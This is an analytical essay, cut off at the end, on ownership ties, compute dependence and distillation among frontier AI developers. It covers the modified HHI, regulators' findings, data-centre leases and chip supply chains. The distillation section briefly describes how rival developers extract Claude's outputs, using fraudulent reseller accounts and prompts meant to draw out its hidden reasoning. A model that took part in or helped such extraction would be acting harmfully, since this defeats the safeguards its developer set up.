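When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's stake was about twice as large as Google's in Anthropic, but it didn't let Microsoft choose the board, because the foundation got the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

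In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that was already a large shareholder. Most of Amazon's money depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet. The new shares diluted the stakes shareholders held in October, including Microsoft's.

Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, have each invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google has had a financial interest in two of its main competitors, Anthropic and xAI. Its interest in xAI comes through SpaceX, which it has partly owned since 2015, long before SpaceX became xAI's parent.

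Venture capital firms once avoided backing direct rivals, but some of the best-known ones now back several AI developers. Sequoia Capital, an early investor in OpenAI, has also invested in xAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts Sequoia's investment in Anthropic at $3 billion. Coatue, another backer of OpenAI, has invested $4.75 billion in Anthropic.

The size of most of these overlapping stakes is hard to determine. Anthropic's filings name only Amazon and Google as significant shareholders, because they don't have to name investors with less than 5 percent unless those investors are selling shares. MGX's stake is presumably below that level. An investor with 4 percent of each of three developers would have little voting power in any of them, but it would learn something about all three, and each might seek more investment from it.

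### The modified HHI

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index assumes that each firm pursues only its own profits. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified version that accounts for shared owners. They assume that a firm's managers try to please its owners, who may also profit from rivals, and pay most attention to the owners with the most control.

Let β_ik be owner i's share of firm k's profits, and let γ_ij be owner i's control over firm j. The value that firm j's managers place on a dollar of firm k's profit, relative to a dollar of their own, is

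λ_jk = (γ_1j β_1k + γ_2j β_2k + …) / (γ_1j β_1j + γ_2j β_2j + …)

The numerator adds up what firm j's owners receive from firm k, weighted by their control over firm j. The denominator does the same for what they receive from firm j itself. The modified index is then

modified HHI = HHI + 10,000 × (the sum of λ_jk s_j s_k over every pair of different firms, counted in both directions)

where s_j and s_k are the firms' shares of the market. If no owner has a stake in more than one firm, every λ is zero and the result is the ordinary HHI. If the same people own all the firms in the same proportions, every λ is 1 and the result is 10,000, as for a monopoly.

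Suppose Alder and Birch, two of the imaginary companies with one landlord, each have half of a market, so the HHI is 5,000. A fund has 20 percent of the shares and votes in each company. Each company has a different founder, who owns the other 80 percent. Each λ is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.06, and the modified HHI is about 5,300.

Now suppose the founders sell their shares to millions of small investors. Their holdings are so small that together they add almost nothing to either sum, which leaves (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2). Both λs rise to 1 and the modified HHI to 10,000, although the fund still owns 20 percent of each company.

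This is partly reasonable, because a fund with 20 percent of the votes can often get its way when nobody else has even 1 percent. But it is hard to believe that two companies with separate managers would therefore behave exactly like a monopoly. The result comes from assuming that control is proportional to votes, which the formula can't test. Anyone using the index has to decide how much control each owner has before calculating it.

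How we assign control matters for the large fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, that own shares in Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet. If we give all the control to whoever can win every vote, the funds add nothing to the modified HHI for those two companies. If we make control proportional to votes, the funds add something, but less than they would without the founders' votes.

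### Google's one-way tie to Anthropic

Google's stake in Anthropic is easier to analyse because Google is itself the competitor. Google gets all of the profit from Gemini and 13.4 percent of Anthropic's, so a dollar of Anthropic's profit is worth 13.4 cents to Google, and λ is 0.134 when Google sets its strategy. λ is zero when Anthropic sets its strategy, because Google has no ordinary votes at Anthropic and the people who control Anthropic presumably have no large stake in Google.

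Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and loses customers who were bringing in $100 million of profit. If $40 million of that goes to Anthropic, Google's share is about $5.4 million, so losing those customers still costs Google almost $95 million. A stake of this size gives Google a reason to compete a little less hard against Anthropic, but it gives Anthropic no such reason.

Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025 can illustrate the effect on a count. Google DeepMind had 26 percent of their total and Anthropic 19 percent, and the HHI was about 2,220. The next table adds today's stake and compares it with two hypothetical arrangements.

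| Google's position in Anthropic | Points added to the HHI | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 4.5 |
| 13.4 percent of profits, no control | 66 | 4.4 |
| Full merger | 988 | 3.1 |
| 13.4 percent of profits, complete control | about 3,750 | 1.7 |

Complete control with a small stake would be worse than a merger. A merged company would lose a dollar for every dollar of lost Claude earnings, whereas Google would lose only 13.4 cents. If Google could give Anthropic orders, it would profit from a decision that brought Google one dollar even if that decision cost Anthropic about seven. In practice, Anthropic's other shareholders could sue long before the losses reached that level.

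The exact figures deserve little weight, since O'Brien and Salop designed their index for firms selling to customers, and shares of computing power aren't market shares. But the second and last rows differ so much that the details probably don't affect the conclusion that Anthropic's independence from Google depends far more on who has the votes than on who gets the profits.

Google's stake could matter more if we are relying on Google to expose a fault in Claude. Asianet Newsable calculates that Google loses about $1.8 billion for each dollar Anthropic's share price falls, so Google has a financial reason to keep quiet about anything that would alarm investors. But it also has a reason to speak up, because Gemini might win Anthropic's customers, and the stake is worth only about 4 percent of Alphabet's market value. I'd guess Google would still publish a serious finding, though perhaps less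 eagerly than a rival that owned no shares.

### The dispute over airlines

Economists have argued for years about whether shared owners soften competition, mostly by studying American airlines. Several large fund managers own shares in most of the big carriers. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu calculated how much shared ownership added to the HHI on each route and compared changes in this figure with changes in the route's ticket prices. They estimated that shared ownership made tickets about 3 to 7 percent more expensive.

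Prices and shared ownership might rise together for some unrelated reason, so Azar, Schmalz and Tecu also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. The deal put more airline shares under one manager, but BlackRock is unlikely to have made it because of conditions on particular routes. Prices rose more on the routes where the deal increased shared ownership the most.

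Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone replied in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the amount shared ownership adds to the HHI depends on market shares as well as on who owns the airlines. Market shares can move with prices for many reasons besides shared ownership. For example, a carrier that cuts its flights on a route may change both. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone separated the two parts and found that the correlation with prices came from the market shares, not from ownership or control.

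This seems a serious problem for the airline result, because an index that mixes cause and effect can't show that shareholders were responsible. It doesn't prove that shared owners never matter. But even if Azar, Schmalz and Tecu are right, their estimate is hard to apply to AI developers, because the fund managers in their study could vote at the airlines' shareholder meetings, and Amazon and Google can't vote at Anthropic's.

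Google's own incentive doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. The economists disagree about whether an airline's managers take account of what their shareholders earn elsewhere, but Google itself owns the Anthropic shares and reports the gains in its own accounts. The dispute matters much more for MGX, Sequoia and the index funds, which could soften competition only by influencing the managers of companies they partly own.

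### What regulators found

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, to be consulted or exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

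The FTC's staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and more expensive for the partners to switch cloud companies. They also warned that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and commercial information that nobody else had. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, is still worried. Lichtenberg quotes her saying in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that concerned regulators.

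The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It had to decide whether each investor had gained enough power over the developer for the deal to count as a merger. The minimum is "material influence" over the developer's policy, which an investor can have with well under half of the votes.

| Partnership | Date of decision | What the CMA decided |
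|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small for a review, so the CMA didn't have to settle the question of influence |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google hadn't gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but hadn't moved up to actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy |

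The CMA closed all three cases without a full investigation, but its Microsoft decision is evidence against counting OpenAI as fully independent. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, and closed the case because that influence hadn't increased enough to create a new merger. OpenAI reorganised seven months later, so the decision doesn't cover the present arrangement.

The CMA's Google decision is the most relevant to the calculation above, and it supports setting Google's control over Anthropic at zero. In the two years since, Google has promised Anthropic tens of billions of dollars more, and Anthropic has promised to spend even more than that on Google's computing. Neither promise comes with votes, so whether the CMA would decide differently today depends on how much influence an investor can have without them.

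### Influence without votes

An investor can influence a company by knowing its plans, attaching conditions to the investment, or being the one the company will have to ask for more money.

Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit, so it doesn't hear the directors' discussions. As a business partner, it can still learn a good deal about Anthropic. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says these sales give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and warns that they may use what they learn to compete with it. Google would still have access to this information if it sold its Anthropic shares.

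The conditions on funding are more likely to change what Anthropic does. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

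Neither condition lets the investor choose a director or veto a model. But if Anthropic delayed a model for six months because of a safety concern, it would lose revenue, and it might then miss a target and lose access to billions of dollars. These terms reward Anthropic for growing faster, so they intensify a race that a shared owner might otherwise slow.

How much this matters depends on how badly the developer needs the money. Anthropic is in a strong position for now. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and it raised another $81 billion from the public in November. An investor that threatened to stay out of the next round would have little leverage over it. Its public listing also lets it sell shares to thousands of investors, none of whom has to be a competitor.

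Its position could change quickly, because it has about $895 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing capacity and data centres, which it has to pay for mainly out of future revenue. If revenue falls short, it will need new money when its bargaining position is weak. Few investors can provide $20 billion, and most of them already own part of another developer. The company might then give investors information, exclusive rights or even votes that it would refuse them today.

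The same investors could also run short of money at the same time. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, and Lichtenberg attributes most of this to Anthropic. If AI companies' shares fell sharply, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, SoftBank and MGX would all lose money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could struggle to raise funds in the same month.

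## Could a developer carry on without its rivals' data centres and chips?

A developer can keep its models running while it looks for a new investor, but not while it looks for new data centres. Google and Meta own most of the computers their AI laboratories use. So does SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was called xAI until it became part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and several of the companies they rent from sell competing models.

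Even developers that own data centres and chips rent a little computing capacity. Epoch AI notes that Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, and Google now rents from SpaceX. But Google and Meta would still have millions of chips if they lost these contracts.

### What Anthropic has promised its rivals

The following table lists Anthropic's largest contracts with rival developers. The minimums for the three cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the other terms come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

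| Supplier | Its own models | Anthropic's commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Grok | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Nova | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | after a serious breach by Amazon |
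| Microsoft | MAI | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |

Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the machines. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic will pay much less if either side ends the lease early.

Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they add up different things. The $518 billion total comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, CNA's version of the Reuters report, gives amounts for six partners that add up to this total. Anthropic enlarged its deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX before the final version of the prospectus.

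Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, combines $417 billion of agreements with an estimate for capacity due between 2028 and 2031. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as leases, so the range probably leaves out most of the ordinary cloud contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion, which equals the top of Tom's Hardware's range. Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the October filing, mixing minimums, ceilings and estimates.

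Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in October, then put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. The last figure is the best to use, though it covers spending up to 2045. Only $70.7 billion of it falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total is uncertain, because a party can still cancel or because the supplier has yet to secure money, buildings or permits.

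Three of the four rivals also sell Claude to their own customers. NDTV Profit reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic measured the 44 percent figure for the first nine months in the same way, the share fell to about 40 percent in the third quarter. So the dependence may be shrinking, but Anthropic would still lose both machines and customers in a break with Amazon.

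### How many suppliers is that?

The formula for an effective number of developers also works for suppliers. Besides the four rivals, Anthropic's filing lists Broadcom ($161.2 billion of equipment leases), the specialist data-centre companies Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion), and the chip designer AMD (about $20 billion). The eight suppliers' shares of the combined amount give an HHI of about 1,670 and an effective number of 6.0, compared with 3.6 for the four rivals alone.

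By that measure Anthropic's supply is just below the level that US competition agencies call highly concentrated. But the amounts cover very different periods. Amazon's $110 billion covers ten years, while SpaceX could receive its $120.5 billion in about three. Spread evenly over their terms, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts come to about $17 billion, $11 billion and $7 billion a year. SpaceX's full rate is $37 billion a year, more than the other three combined. Using these annual amounts, the effective number for the four rivals falls from 3.6 to 2.8.

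### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX acquired xAI before filing to go public in May 2026. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) presents the acquisition as a way to combine xAI's software with SpaceX's rockets and eventually put AI data centres in orbit. In early May, Elon Musk announced that xAI would cease to be a separate company, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The legal entity survives as a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary, which now rents data-centre capacity to its competitor Anthropic.

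On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the building to its other data centres. If so, SpaceX rented out a building that was less useful for its own work on Grok than it was to a tenant.

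The lease soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was also training Grok 5. By June Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips. After the first three months, either side could end the lease by giving 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. His reason, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, was that SpaceX might need the computing power back.

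By October the parties had raised the rate to $3.1 billion a month, starting in December, and postponed the earliest notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared these terms with SpaceX's filings and found that every amendment had kept the 90-day notice clause. The lease could therefore end in stages between April and June 2027, two years early.

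Google became the second tenant. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google*, 2026). The Dallas Express reports that the deal covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips and that either party can give 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google described the deal as a short-term bridge, though Musk said in late November that Google wanted more compute (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

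SpaceX could therefore give notice to two of Grok's main competitors within a few months of each other, though there is no sign yet that it will. In November an unconfirmed note on X claimed that Anthropic's lease would end by mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports Musk's reply that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

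### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has filed to go public only confidentially, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and press reports for details of its contracts. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which had been its main cloud provider for years. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years. It announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and added $100 billion to it the following February. Its contracts with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, are worth up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI also rents from Google, but neither company has published the amount.

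Without Google, these figures give an effective number of 2.9 suppliers. The companies may have revised some of the contracts since, so this is a rougher estimate than Anthropic's 6.0. But the dependence on rivals looks similar. Microsoft and Amazon account for about 55 percent of OpenAI's listed commitments, while Anthropic's four rivals account for 60 percent of its named ones. Oracle has no frontier model to protect, so it is a less worrying supplier in a race, though its data centres can still fail.

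OpenAI is trying to widen its supply through Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. Stargate would make OpenAI less dependent on other developers but still dependent on Oracle.

### Taking away one supplier

A removal test estimates how much computing power a developer would keep if a supplier disappeared and how long it would need to replace the rest, which contract values don't show.

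| Developer | Supplier removed | Computing it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SpaceX | more than 90 percent |
| SpaceXAI | any rival | nearly all |
| Meta | any one cloud company | probably most |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | 50 to 75 percent |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at most 58 percent at the end of 2025, probably more now |
| Anthropic | Google | about 80 percent or less |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 65 percent, by contract value |
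| OpenAI | Oracle | about 58 percent, by contract value |

These figures are rough estimates. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. SpaceX reported about $5.0 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's computing by cost.

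SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing is smaller when measured in chips. The 325,000 chips in the June agreement equal perhaps 560,000 H100s, if each of the newer ones is worth about 2.5 H100s. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and at fourfold annual growth it would have had 2.4 million by the middle of 2026. SpaceX would have supplied slightly under a quarter of these. Anthropic says its short-term computing costs "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, which would explain at least part of the difference between the two shares.

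The Amazon estimate is based on the Rainier campus in Indiana, which gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon, so without Amazon it would have kept at most 58 percent of its computing. Google promised to bring at least a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The Google estimate compares that with forecasts that Anthropic will have five or six gigawatts by then.

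Replacing a lost supplier could take weeks or more than a year. By late 2025, CoreWeave needed only weeks to install chips after delivery, down from about three months, so a provider with spare hardware could help quickly. But Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice and Anthropic had to order new capacity, the gap could last 9 to 15 months. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX lease can end before much of the replacement capacity arrives. Of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments, Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by September 2027.

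Anthropic can fill some of the gap by paying more, and its third-quarter results give a rough idea of the cost. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which Anthropic attributes mainly to short-term computing and matching employees' donations. It could probably afford several such quarters with the money from its flotation, if someone had machines to rent to it.

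Losing half its computing wouldn't necessarily stop Anthropic from serving its customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that paying customers used at most 27 percent of its computing in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Anthropic could keep Claude running for hospitals and banks by cutting research, but it might then fall too far behind to act as a check on a more advanced rival.

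The test also removes only one supplier from one developer. If SpaceX took back all its machines, Anthropic and Google would both need replacements at the same time, and Anthropic might turn to Google for capacity that Google itself needed.

### Different chip designers, one factory

Anthropic's suppliers look less varied when grouped by chip designer. Broadcom's leases are for Google's TPUs, and SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda all provide Nvidia chips. If we treat Google's contract as entirely for TPUs and Amazon's as entirely for its own Trainium chips, Anthropic's effective number falls from 6.0 suppliers to 2.8 designers. Google designed the chips for about 43 percent of the named commitments, although it directly supplies only 18 percent. Google couldn't switch off the TPUs Anthropic leases through Broadcom, but it could affect the supply of later versions.

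Using chips from several designers protects a developer against a fault in Nvidia's chips or a decision by Nvidia to favour other buyers. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it could move some of that work without starting again. A developer that had written all its software for Nvidia's chips would need longer to switch.

However, all four designers use the same manufacturer for their main AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC makes the processors and does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit. It buys its most advanced printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment. These machines use very short wavelengths of light to print a chip's finest features.

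In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu measures concentration at each of these stages.

| Stage | HHI | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and three firms make essentially all of it. The packaging figure is the square of one firm's share, which is about 90 percent. If the true share were 80 percent, the HHI would be about 6,400 or slightly more, and the effective number would still be below 1.6.

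Buying from Google, Amazon and Nvidia gives a developer no protection against the loss of TSMC, because TSMC makes the chips for all three. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but a designer would have to adapt its chips to their factories, and both companies, like TSMC, buy lithography machines from ASML.

Losing a chip factory would affect developers more slowly than losing a data centre. If TSMC stopped production for a year, every developer would keep the chips it already had, and Claude and ChatGPT would keep running. But the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave developers with about a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Losing ASML would take even longer to affect them, because TSMC could keep using its existing machines for as long as it could maintain them.

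A stoppage at TSMC would also hit all the frontier developers at once. It might slow them all without changing who was ahead, though Google and Meta could move chips from advertising to AI research, and Anthropic couldn't. TSMC and ASML have no frontier models, so unless a government intervened they would have little reason to single out one developer. TSMC's factories matter less than Amazon's data centres to a hospital worried about losing its AI supplier next week, but more to someone estimating how many developers could train a frontier model in 2029.

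Akimitsu adds that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the input is a small part of that cost. The danger is that the supply stops altogether, a problem that even a developer with $100 billion couldn't solve with money.

### Would a supplier cut off a large customer?

One could object that these contracts tie suppliers as tightly as they tie Anthropic. A landlord that cut off Anthropic would lose years of rent and might face a large damages claim. SpaceX received 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from Customer B. Amazon built much of its Rainier campus around Anthropic's needs, and some suppliers have guaranteed part of the financing. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which outside lenders buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic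 stops paying, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to about $43 billion.

This is good evidence that no supplier wants to ruin Anthropic. Anthropic's failure would hurt Broadcom especially badly, because TPUs suit fewer customers than Nvidia chips and would be harder to lease again. Amazon and Google would also lose money on their shares in Anthropic.

But the protection is weaker when computing is scarce, because SpaceX could then easily find another customer, while Anthropic would struggle to replace the capacity. In late May the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its Anthropic contracts. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on them, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could go to its own models. If so, ending the lease would cost SpaceX much less than 34.5 percent of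 its revenue.

SpaceX depends more on Anthropic's business than Amazon does, but its contract is easier to end. SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic and will be free to give notice in January. Anthropic's $11 billion a year is less than 2 percent of Amazon's sales, so Amazon could survive without it, but their contract binds both companies until 2036.

Long contracts can also fail without anyone choosing to break them. Nscale still has to raise some of the money for its part, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal can lapse if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. A bankrupt landlord might owe Anthropic damages it couldn't pay. A flood or cyberattack could also close a data centre.

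A supplier could also hold back a rival without cutting it off. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly see it as a competitor. A supplier that delivered new machines three months late could slow a rival's research without losing much revenue, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary construction delay.

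The protection would probably fail if a landlord came to value a lead in AI more than rent. Suppose SpaceX had a model that could do most AI research by itself, as Cotra expects future systems to do, and needed more chips to pull ahead. SpaceX might then hope to gain far more than the $37 billion a year that Anthropic pays it, and taking back the chips would speed up Grok while slowing down Claude. The current terms allow SpaceX to do this lawfully with three months' notice, which is roughly Anthropic's current lead over developers a few points behind it.

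## Does training on a rival's outputs make a developer dependent on it?

A developer with its own shareholders and data centres may still train partly on a competitor's outputs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Between them, they named Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, four of the ten developers within twelve months of the best model in September. If those four could keep up only by copying, the number of developers able to keep up on their own would be closer to six.

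### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a rival's model takes more work, starting with getting access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese buyers often go through "transfer stations", resellers that open accounts under false identities and hide where requests come from.

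The developer then sends the teacher a huge number of questions that exercise the skills it wants the student to learn, such as fixing faulty code. It saves the answers and, if possible, the reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning is especially useful because it gives the student a method to copy as well as a result. This is why Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning. Distillers look for prompts that make Claude write it out anyway.

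After throwing away the bad answers, the developer trains the student on the rest. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, so the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Ordinary language-model training uses the same calculation, but on text from the web instead of the teacher's answers.

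A teacher model can also score answers instead of writing them. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and training makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, a student trained this way might become better than its teacher at some tasks.

Two other kinds of contact are easy to confuse with distillation. The web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of a rival's outputs without meaning to. Engineers also use rivals' models as tools. Buntz (2026), in *From DeepMind to Colossus*, reports that in January Anthropic banned xAI from using Claude after discovering that xAI's engineers were running it through Cursor, a coding program. Claude may have helped them write software faster, but that alone wouldn't put any of Claude's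 answers into Grok's training data. xAI could have switched to another coding assistant and lost only some time.

### The accusations and the evidence

OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved beyond copying reasoning and were combining AI-generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

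In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It based this on internet addresses, payment methods and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

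Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them, over periods of very different lengths.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
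| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals don't measure how much each student learned. Over one ten-day period, for example, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build training software and study model designs, which is closer to what xAI's engineers did.

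Public exposure doesn't seem to have deterred Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way in June and September, Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after 5 June. But Anthropic may just have found more of the traffic by September.

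The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes it as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were much more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

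### What the accused say, and what outsiders can check

Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, as 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. He said a new training method got as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as would normally take 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. His concession carries some weight because OpenAI had reason to claim the opposite.

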